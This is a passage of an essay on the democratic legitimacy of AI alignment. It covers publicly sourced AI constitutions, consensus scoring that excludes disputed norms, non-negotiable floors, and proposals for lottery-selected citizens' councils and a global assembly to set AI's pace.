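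The distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove the objection. Schuster and Kilov can direct it at the procedure that produced the principles, which in the 2023 exercise included the recruitment filter, the deleted statements and the cut-off of 0.723. Choosing rules and implementing them are also harder to separate in practice, because the public's constitution doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. The choice of training process therefore partly determined which norms the model follows.

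### Is a chatbot's refusal coercive?

A stronger case for giving the public control would be that without it, companies coerce people. Suppose Iris is campaigning for her mayor's opponent. She asks a chatbot to write each of her neighbours a message based on what she knows about them, but it refuses because its developer has banned tailored political content.

Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is a more pressing worry here than authority, because the chatbot doesn't order Iris to do anything. Even if the public had chosen the rule, she would have no obvious duty to respect it by writing general messages instead. But the company may be restricting what she can do. They argue that this gives a reason to prefer democratic control to control by experts only if four things are true:

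1. A developer can coerce users through the norms it gives an AI system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts choosing the norms could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

The first condition is plausible in principle. A company could coerce someone by controlling what she may do with an AI system, just as an abusive partner can by controlling what she may do with her bank account. But whether Iris is coerced depends on her alternatives. If she can easily write the messages herself or use a chatbot with different rules, she is in much the same position as the bowler who can join another club. If everyone had to shop through one AI assistant, and it refused to buy meat for moral reasons, its users would have a much stronger complaint.

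On the second condition, defenders of democratic control say that coercion needs a justification, and that nobody is certain enough about morality to justify it by appealing to the correct norms. This is in some tension with their apparent certainty that unjustified coercion is wrong. Perhaps people can be surer about that than about the ethics of meat or political messages.

The third condition runs into the bootstrapping problem. Steingrüber and Baum add that people who disagree deeply may agree on very few norms. A developer would then have to add other norms to make the system safe, which would bring back the threat of coercion. The 2023 exercise partly fits this worry, because the constitution left out statements that divided the groups.

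As for the fourth condition, experts could also avoid coercing people by making several systems with different norms available. Or they could justify their choice of norms by weighing moral views according to how probable they are and how much is at stake. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgment and public input may work best, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that are too similar.

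Their point about alternatives considerably weakens the charge that a single company coerces its users. The point is less convincing if a few companies dominate the market and adopt similar rules, because Iris can't escape a restriction by switching to a company that has the same one. Alternatives also don't help people who are affected by what others do with AI. Iris's neighbours can't choose whether she sends them messages designed to exploit what she knows about them. The mayor would be worse off if there were more chatbots, because users who wanted a joke about his stammer could find one that would write it.

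### Treating everyone's claims fairly

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that how an AI system operates must be justifiable to everyone it affects, including people with different values. They reject the ideas that it should just do what its user intends, or that being helpful, honest and harmless is enough. Instead, they propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a process that treats everyone's claims fairly, because they worry that developers may otherwise impose their values on people or even dominate them.

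A claim, unlike a preference, needs a reason other people can recognise. The user who asks for a joke about the mayor's stammer has a claim to express himself and to use a tool he has paid for. The mayor has a claim not to be humiliated for a disability. If the chatbot jokes about the mayor's long speeches instead, the user loses one joke but can still mock the mayor's politics. If it jokes about the stammer, the mayor loses something more important to him. A principle against mocking disabilities therefore seems easier to justify to both of them, and the argument doesn't change if 70 people want the joke instead of 60.

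This explains better than preference counting why the mayor matters, but it is harder to put into practice. Someone has to decide who is affected, which of their wishes count as claims, and when a process has been fair to all of them. The sixty who think comedy should spare nobody will say that their claim to free expression has been undervalued. Huang and colleagues present their method as one possible approach to a fair process, because every participant could speak and vote on equal terms. That meets part of the standard, but people outside the United States had no say, and the participants did not have an equal role in deciding which statements to delete or how much agreement to require.

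### What cross-group agreement leaves out

Huang and colleagues describe group-aware consensus as a guard against the "tyranny of the majority", and it does make it harder for a large group to impose a rule on a smaller one. The disability principle also shows that a public vote can add a protection that developers had left out. But people most need a right when others dispute it, and this score excludes disputed statements.

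Suppose the hundred people who ranked the jokes about the mayor now use Polis, and it puts the sixty in one group and the forty in the other. All of the forty agree that "the AI should not mock disabilities", but only six of the sixty do. Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement gives the statement a score of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The opposite statement, that the AI should joke about anything, has the support of the other 54 and none of the forty, so its score is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and neither statement gets into the constitution.

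Although each group has blocked a rule it disliked, the result can still favour one side, because the chatbot has to do something when a user asks for the joke. If its other training favours doing what users ask, the mayor has no protection. Requiring wide agreement protects whatever happens by default, as it does when searches of Ruth's kitchen need all five votes.

The score also protects only minorities that form their own opinion groups. For example, roughly one adult in a hundred stammers. If people who stammer have other opinions as varied as everyone else's, Polis will spread them across both groups, and they will have no veto in either.

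OpenAI's data show how searching for compatible views can change the reasons behind a protection. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that the 2025 participants had written or rated. In one prompt, an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants who rated the following criteria favoured all of them: warn him about the law, avoid repeating the stereotype, state a clear moral objection, and keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

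The last two are hard to satisfy together. The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt, keeping up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Under the shorter list for this prompt, the chatbot should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. The list leaves out both the moral objection and the request for neutrality. Women keep some protection, but the chatbot no longer has to say that discriminating against them is wrong.

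Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter lists often reflect the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. They also published the full, conflicting criteria, so a developer can see which views the shorter lists left out. But someone still has to decide whether an omitted view was a mere preference or a claim that the developer should have respected.

### A fixed floor

One response is to exclude some norms from the vote. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers shouldn't align AI with aggregated preferences, because people often reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" that applies whatever users or raters prefer. The system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, and it must be factually accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. Above this floor, it can adapt to local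 customs and to the many values on which people reasonably disagree.

A chatbot does not weigh the three limits against the user's goals. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial, however many sales that would bring. If it can't do what the user wants within the limits, it refuses. The limits would stop it from helping someone pay a bribe even where most people regard bribery as normal.

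A floor like this meets one requirement of a right against the majority, since it doesn't give way when more people object to it. It also has some support in what people say they want, as truthfulness was the most common request in the PRISM survey. Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as based on what people hope for from AI when they reflect, but this appeal to reflective wishes faces the same difficulties as predicting what people would want if they knew more.

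The floor's content is also not designed to protect minorities. The joke about the stammer may be honest, accurate and legal. A law can apply predictably to everyone and still bar Salma from teaching, and Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They see a conflict between law and honesty in Europe's right to be forgotten, which lets people have some search results about them removed. They would have an AI system obey that law, but as narrowly as possible and with a notice that something is missing. Their floor mainly protects the reliability of an AI system's answers, and a person's right to privacy can seem to interfere with that.

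To protect the mayor, the floor would need to include a principle about people's equal standing. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) argues that people's preferences are evidence about how AI should behave but not the final standard. It suggests a useful test, which is whether a principle would still be defensible if the identities, interests and relative numbers of the affected groups changed. "Don't mock people for their disabilities" passes fairly easily. "Write whichever joke most raters prefer" is harder to defend once the person judging it imagines being the one who stammers.

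This test helps people reason about a floor, but it doesn't determine which floor they should adopt. The sixty might say they would accept jokes about their own disabilities, and some would probably mean it. A developer that adopts the floor anyway has to defend it as morally right, and can't say that the public authorised it. Its critics may then fairly ask why a company should decide which rights are fundamental. Anthropic's absolute limits on weapons raise this question less sharply than a rule about comedy would, because hardly anyone objects to them.

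### Reading a constitution as Dworkin reads law

A constitution might protect people in ways its words don't spell out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, because both have to apply general language to cases nobody foresaw. The paper draws on Ronald Dworkin, who regarded rights as trumps over the ordinary counting of preferences. Dworkin also thought that a judge in a hard case should look for the principles that fit the existing law and show it in its best moral light, and then decide the case by those principles.

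The 2023 public constitution has no rule about jokes, but it includes principles favouring respectful answers and understanding of people with disabilities. A model that treats these as separate instructions may weigh them against each other or follow whichever best fits the request. On Dworkin's approach, it would interpret them in light of what justifies them. The best justification may be that people with disabilities are entitled to be treated as equals, which would also count against mocking the mayor's stammer. He could then be protected from such jokes even though no statement about comedy that protected him would have won enough support on Polis.

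If the sixty had voted down a rule against mocking disabilities, they could fairly object that the model was putting it back under another name. They could also argue that the request to present all sides without bias expresses a principle of free expression. Jeremy Waldron makes the same complaint about judges who find contested rights in general language, and Luc would probably sympathise.

Such a constitution also may not have underlying principles to discover. A thousand people voted on separate statements, and majorities can accept inconsistent claims even when each voter is consistent. Dworkin could answer that legislatures are no more coherent, and that judges should still try to read the law as if it had a single author. But centuries of decisions and reasons limit what a judge can plausibly say a country's law means, while a list of a few dozen short instructions leaves its interpreter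 much freer.

A court also publishes its reasons, other judges can reverse it, and its decisions guide later cases. Caputo treats giving reasons and building on precedent as central to judging. A chatbot that interprets its constitution in a private conversation sets no precedent unless the developer collects such cases and trains on them. If it reads the disability principle broadly one day and narrowly the next, the mayor can appeal only to the company, which can then change the training or rewrite the constitution.

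## Citizens' assemblies for AI: can a sample decide for everyone?

A person who objects to how a chatbot interprets its constitution has to appeal to the company that wrote it. Two proposals from 2026 would give some of the company's power to ordinary people chosen by lottery. One would have 100 Americans choose constitutions for AI models, and the other would have an assembly drawn from the whole world decide how fast companies develop the most powerful models. In both, a small group would study the question and make a decision that applies to everyone.

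### A council that chooses constitutions

Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 people from across the United States. Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing with materials compiled by AI experts in government and industry. They would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had collected 100,000 electronic signatures.

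The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check each candidate constitution for missing essential parts and undue risks, and study how models trained on it behaved. The chosen constitutions would last two years, unless AI advanced so much that CAISI called the council back early. Later councils could keep, amend or replace them.

The federal government would then buy models only from developers that had adopted one of the three. A developer could refuse and lose the contracts, or sell other customers a model with different rules. Frazier expects few companies to give up the government's business and thinks large firms and non-profits would come to prefer the same standard.

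Frazier doubts that Congress should choose the constitutions, because much of the public would reflexively reject its choice. But Congress or the president would have to create the council and could later abolish it. The council's legal power would therefore come from elected politicians, who may set conditions on what the government buys.

Frazier relies on the council's mixed membership to keep out constitutions that serve narrow interests. He names no other safeguard for minorities and doesn't specify a voting rule. Suppose 60 members think comedy should spare nobody, 40 want to forbid jokes about disabilities, and each group has three favourite constitutions. If everyone votes for three and the top three win, the 60 choose all three winners. Under a proportional rule such as the single transferable vote, the 40 would get one of the three places. Any group of 26 can secure a place under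 that rule, because 100 people can't form four such groups.

That still wouldn't protect the mayor, because a developer has to adopt only one of the three constitutions and could pick one of the sixty's. All three would have to forbid the joke. American courts could strike down a contract condition that violated constitutional rights, but those rights mostly restrict governments, and the mayor's complaint is about a company.

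### An assembly that sets the pace

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, want an assembly to deal with a different problem, the race to develop AI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needed pacing. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such agreement doesn't stop the race, because each company fears its competitors and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

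They compare the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose two countries would each gain 4 if both slowed down, a country that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and a country that slows down alone gains nothing. If one country thinks the other will slow down with probability p, its expected gain from slowing down is 4p, which exceeds 3 only if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, it should race. If inspections raise p to 0.9, the expected gain from slowing down is 3.6, so the country does better by slowing down even if nobody forces it to.

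This depends on what winning the race is worth. If a country gains 6 instead of 3 by racing while the other slows down, racing is better whatever the other does, and more trust won't help. President Trump seems to see it this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the country that leads. Their plan can work only if both governments come to believe that.

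Landemore and Tang think there would be enough trust if the parties could verify that everyone was keeping to the agreed pace and had a witness they all found credible. Companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their systems, but evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits won't reassure a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

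A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described how the world might build up to a global assembly on AI. First, companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a short statement of what AI should and should never do. People would then discuss the draft online, moderated by AI systems. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could ratify, change or replace the earlier drafts.

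Landemore compares the legal force of the resulting constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments would damage their reputations by ignoring it. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies.

In five national polls that Hendrix reviews, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But the polls asked different questions, and respondents didn't have to consider the possible downsides of a slowdown, which an assembly could study before deciding. The essay *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and reviewing afterwards how institutions behaved. It would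 leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. Setting the pace of AI involves both, since an assembly could decide what chance of disaster is too high, but specialists would have to estimate that chance for a particular model.

Suppose Amara, a teacher in Lagos, has a son with a rare disease and hopes AI will help researchers find a treatment. If the assembly votes for a slower pace, the treatment may come too late. Landemore's plan would report regional differences in the first consultation, but that wouldn't help Amara, because parents in her position live everywhere. Her main protection is that nobody has to obey the assembly, but other minorities would need it to have power. A small island nation that considers the AI race reckless, for example, would be exposed to whatever the companies do if the assembly couldn't enforce a slowdown.

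### What a lottery of 100 contains

In a simple lottery, every eligible person has the same chance of selection. Frazier's council would give each of roughly 250 million adult Americans about one chance in 2.5 million per term. Over 30 councils in 60 years, the chance of serving at least once would be about one in 80,000.

Most people decline such invitations, and those who accept tend to be better educated and more interested in politics. Organisers therefore usually invite a large random sample, then draw a final group from the volunteers that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. This is called stratified sampling. Tang describes how Taiwan used it in 2024 after a wave of fraudulent online adverts made with deepfakes. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about the adverts, and chose a group of 447 people that statistically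 matched the population.

The second draw makes the group match the population better by giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 300 men and 100 women volunteer for 100 places and the organisers want 50 of each, each man has a one-in-six chance and each woman one in two.

Stratification helps only the groups that organisers think to include. Suppose two per cent of adults belong to an untracked minority whose members are as likely as anyone else to volunteer. An assembly of 100 will contain two of them on average, but the number varies. The probability of exactly k of them is C(100, k) · 0.02^k · 0.98^(100 − k).

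| Members of the minority among the 100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 27% |
| Three | 18% |
| Four | 9% |
| Five or more | 5% |

About one council in eight would have nobody from this minority. For a minority of one per cent, such as adults who stammer, 37 per cent of councils would have nobody. Organisers could reserve two places, but many groups could ask for the same. Two sexes, four age bands, four regions, three levels of education and five ethnic groups make 480 combinations, nearly five for every seat, so organisers usually match each characteristic separately. Two members in reserved places also couldn't outvote the other 98, so they could only try to persuade them.

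Chance also affects which side has a majority on the council. Suppose 55 per cent of Americans would support a proposal after studying it. By the same arithmetic as in the jury theorem, a random council of 100 would have a majority for it only about 82 per cent of the time, while a council of 1,000 almost always would. Tang's claim that samples of 1,000 and 10,000 tend to agree is plausible, but it doesn't show that 100 people are enough when opinion is closely divided.

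### Must everyone else defer blindly?

Landemore thinks lotteries choose representatives more democratically than elections do. Her book *Politics Without Politicians*, which she discusses in Connecticut Public's *We don’t need politicians* (2026), argues for rule by citizens. Everyone in a lottery can be chosen, while candidates for office need money, free time and connections. Qubit's *Létezik demokrácia választás nélkül?* (2026) reports that Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator who also favours lotteries, says elections give an advantage to people willing to lie. The same article notes that voters have little reason to study the issues, much less than someone with one vote in 100, because one vote among millions almost never changes the result.

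Landemore also argued in earlier work that a group with varied experience can make better decisions than a group of similar experts, because its members notice different problems and make different mistakes. If this is right, choosing members by lottery gives people an equal chance of power and also produces reasonably good judgment, which is roughly what David Estlund asks of a political procedure.

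In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a powerful assembly would require everyone else to defer blindly. She means that they would have to do what the assembly decides without being able to judge or control whether its decision fits their own considered beliefs. Suppose Iris lives in the United States, is not on Frazier's council, and wants a chatbot to write political messages tailored to each of her neighbours. At first, 70 of the council's 100 members agree with her that chatbots should do this, the same share as in the country. After the briefing only 45 do, and the council picks three constitutions that forbid it.

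The council's supporters can tell Iris that people like her made the decision. But they were like her before the briefing. Of the 70 who began on her side, 25 have since changed their minds, and she can't tell whether she would have. Lafont argues that a lottery makes an assembly resemble the public, but study and discussion then make it resemble the public less. Discussion can affect the vote only by changing members' opinions, and because those opinions have changed, the council no longer represents what the public thinks.

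A defender could say that the council shows what the public would think if it knew more. The council is better evidence of this than Yudkowsky's imagined AI could offer, because actual people have done the thinking. But Otto and Iris didn't consent to a rule merely because they might have if they had been better informed.

Defenders of Landemore's view can answer that people already defer to elected politicians, who vote on long bills that hardly anyone else has read. Lafont replies that voters choose between parties with known programmes and can remove those who disappoint them. Council members chosen by lottery have no programme when they are picked and can't be voted out. William Riker, who thought voting was valuable mainly as a way to remove rulers, would have objected for the same reason. Still, voters have only loose control over representatives whose work they seldom follow, so the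 difference is one of degree.

A referendum after the assembly would answer Lafont's objection most directly. Irish voters made the final decision on abortion after their Citizens' Assembly reported, so no one had to defer to its members. But the United States has never held a national referendum, and a worldwide one is hard to imagine. Voters could also reject a careful recommendation after a few minutes' thought, which would lose some of the benefit of having an assembly.

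An advisory role also avoids blind deference. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) reports that assembly proposals are often not binding, and that most of the promoters its writer interviewed see this as a strength. In Brussels, for example, 45 citizens sit with 15 members of the regional parliament to propose policies. Lafont accepts assemblies that advise, alert the public to a neglected problem or challenge a government's decision. But if assemblies only advise, politicians can adopt the proposals they already liked and ignore the rest, as AI companies can after a consultation.

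The council could also publish its reasons. If Iris learns that tailored messages helped campaigns frighten particular voters into staying at home, she can judge the argument herself and defer less blindly. However, 100 people may agree on a result without sharing any reason for it, like the judges in Ruth's case. Iris also no longer needs the council's authority if its reasons convince her, and if they don't, she needs another reason to comply, such as the fairness of the lottery.

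Niko Kolodny's idea of social equality might supply that reason. Council members have far more influence than Iris for two years, but they didn't get it through rank or wealth, and they return to ordinary life afterwards. That seems enough to justify small or temporary decisions. It is less convincing for an irreversible decision about AI, because the next council could not correct it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on temporary assemblies and should instead study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Iris belongs to such a public whenever she argues with her neighbours, and a council of 100 doesn't replace that public.

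### Who belongs in the draw?

Frazier's lottery leaves out Amara, who prepares her lessons with an American chatbot whose answers could change if the council picked new constitutions. A vote can't settle whether she should have been eligible, because someone would first have to decide whether she could take part in it, and a second vote on that would raise the same question. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this as the boundary problem in 1983. It is the most basic form of the bootstrapping problem, since there can't be a majority until someone has decided who can vote.

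One answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. Frazier expects the council's influence to spread well beyond federal contracts, and companies often sell the same model around the world, so Amara would qualify. But who is affected depends on what the council decides. Amara may notice nothing if it keeps the existing rules, but a ban on chatbots discussing religion may ruin her lessons. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle, taken seriously, covers everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is close to everyone in the world.

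A second answer is to include only people subject to the decision, meaning those it binds by law or force. Federal purchasing rules bind American agencies and the companies that sell to them, under laws that Americans have to obey. Amara isn't subject to those laws, so the council can leave her out. But non-citizens living in the United States are subject to them, and Frazier's plan is for a body of citizens.

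Amara could argue that a chatbot's rules also govern her, since she can use it only under those rules. As with coercion, this depends on whether she can easily switch to a model with different rules. If every good model follows the council's constitutions, those constitutions may limit her work as much as a regulation from her own government.

The two principles seem to justify different claims. People subject to a rule can claim an equal say in making it, while people affected by it can claim to have their interests considered. The council could meet the second claim by hearing from users abroad and letting developers adapt their models for other countries. Amara could reasonably find this inadequate if the council ignored what those users said.

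Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which can include the public at large, but let groups have different weights at different stages of AI development. They want people to set these weights democratically, perhaps through a council advised by experts, though someone would then have to decide who sits on that council.

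Deciding whom to include is less of a problem for a global assembly, because it includes people everywhere. It still leaves out children and people who are not yet born, who have a great deal at stake if AI could cause human extinction. Allocating seats by population could also make the assembly less credible to the governments it has to reassure. In an assembly of 100, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. Both governments might refuse to let it settle what they regard as a matter of national security.

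Landemore admits that the chatbot consultation in her first stage would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a good reason to make a first draft easy to change. But the excluded women had no duty to wait patiently for the correction, and people without internet access could say that they have no duty to wait patiently for a constitution for AI to be corrected either.

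### Can AI extend the discussion to millions?

Lafont's objection would matter less if everyone could join the discussion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) say in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. They think AI could make larger discussions affordable by prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and moderating exchanges.

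In the best-known experiment on this, from 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain, in groups of about five, privately wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule that selects the Condorcet winner, the statement that beats every other one in head-to-head votes, whenever there is one. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

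Across the experiments, with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' statements about 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. Group members' opinions moved closer together after they used the system, but not when they only read each other's opinions. The researchers found similar results with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They also reported that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

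The participants' preference for the machine was modest, and they were discussing questions they had no power to decide. In a group of five, each person could also easily see whether the statement had left out her view, and object if it had. In a consultation of 100 million people, a ten-point summary could leave out the views of a two per cent minority, or two million people.

Later research suggests this is a real danger. Enríquez and colleagues cite several studies that found minority views under-represented in language models' summaries and training text. Landemore reports an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The values in the models' output were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and tended to cover a narrower moral range than those of people worldwide.

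Landemore suggests having several models debate each other, so that people can inspect which positions they raised and abandoned. This might catch some omissions, but models with similar training may leave out the same minority. Her second stage, in which people discuss and correct the draft, seems a better safeguard. Enríquez and colleagues, who are more cautious, want AI to help citizens find information and express themselves, but want language models kept at a distance from formal decisions. Using chatbots to draft a global constitution, even a provisional one, comes close to giving them a part in such decisions.

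Taiwan gave AI a smaller role. According to Tang, participants met online at 44 tables of ten, where AI systems showed transcripts, summarised what people said and reminded quiet members to speak. A proposal could go forward only if everyone at the table could live with it, so any member could block it. This rule kept out the most drastic ideas. But a random table of ten has only an 18 per cent chance of including anyone from a two per cent minority, so about 36 of the 44 tables could have reached agreement without a member of that minority present.

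### How much control would change hands?

Bachmann and colleagues divide AI development into stages and ask where the public could have a say. The stages include authorising a use of AI, collecting data, labelling it, choosing a model's architecture, setting its training objectives and aligning its behaviour. The two proposals of 2026 would affect only some of these stages.

| Stage | Frazier's council | Landemore and Tang's assembly |
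|---|---|---|
| Whether to build or use a system | Only which models the government buys | How quickly more powerful models arrive |
| Data, labels and architecture | Left to developers | Left to developers |
| Training objectives and alignment | Chooses three sets of principles | Not part of setting the pace |

The size of the transfer also depends on how binding the public's decision is. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) introduced a scale for this called "Democracy Levels", which Bachmann and colleagues describe as running from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Frazier's council would rank well above a company survey, because a developer that ignored it would lose government contracts. But others would write the candidates, and developers would choose among the three winners and carry out the training. Landemore and Tang's assembly would decide something more important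 but have less power to enforce its decision.

Bachmann and colleagues also suggest treating a finished AI system as an aggregation rule and examining how it responds to people's preferences. We can apply this to the council by imagining that its members' views change. This could change how millions of chatbots behave if the candidate constitutions differ widely. But if the companies submit nearly identical constitutions and no public campaign collects 100,000 signatures, the chatbots would behave much as before, even if the members changed their minds completely.

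If the global assembly voted for slower AI development, companies would slow down only if they expected their rivals to do the same. They would have little reason to expect that if the assembly had never changed anyone's behaviour. The plan therefore needs at least one powerful government or company to comply before the assembly has earned much trust. A country could reduce the risk of slowing down alone by first agreeing to a short slowdown that inspectors can verify, and extending it only if its rivals keep to the same limit.
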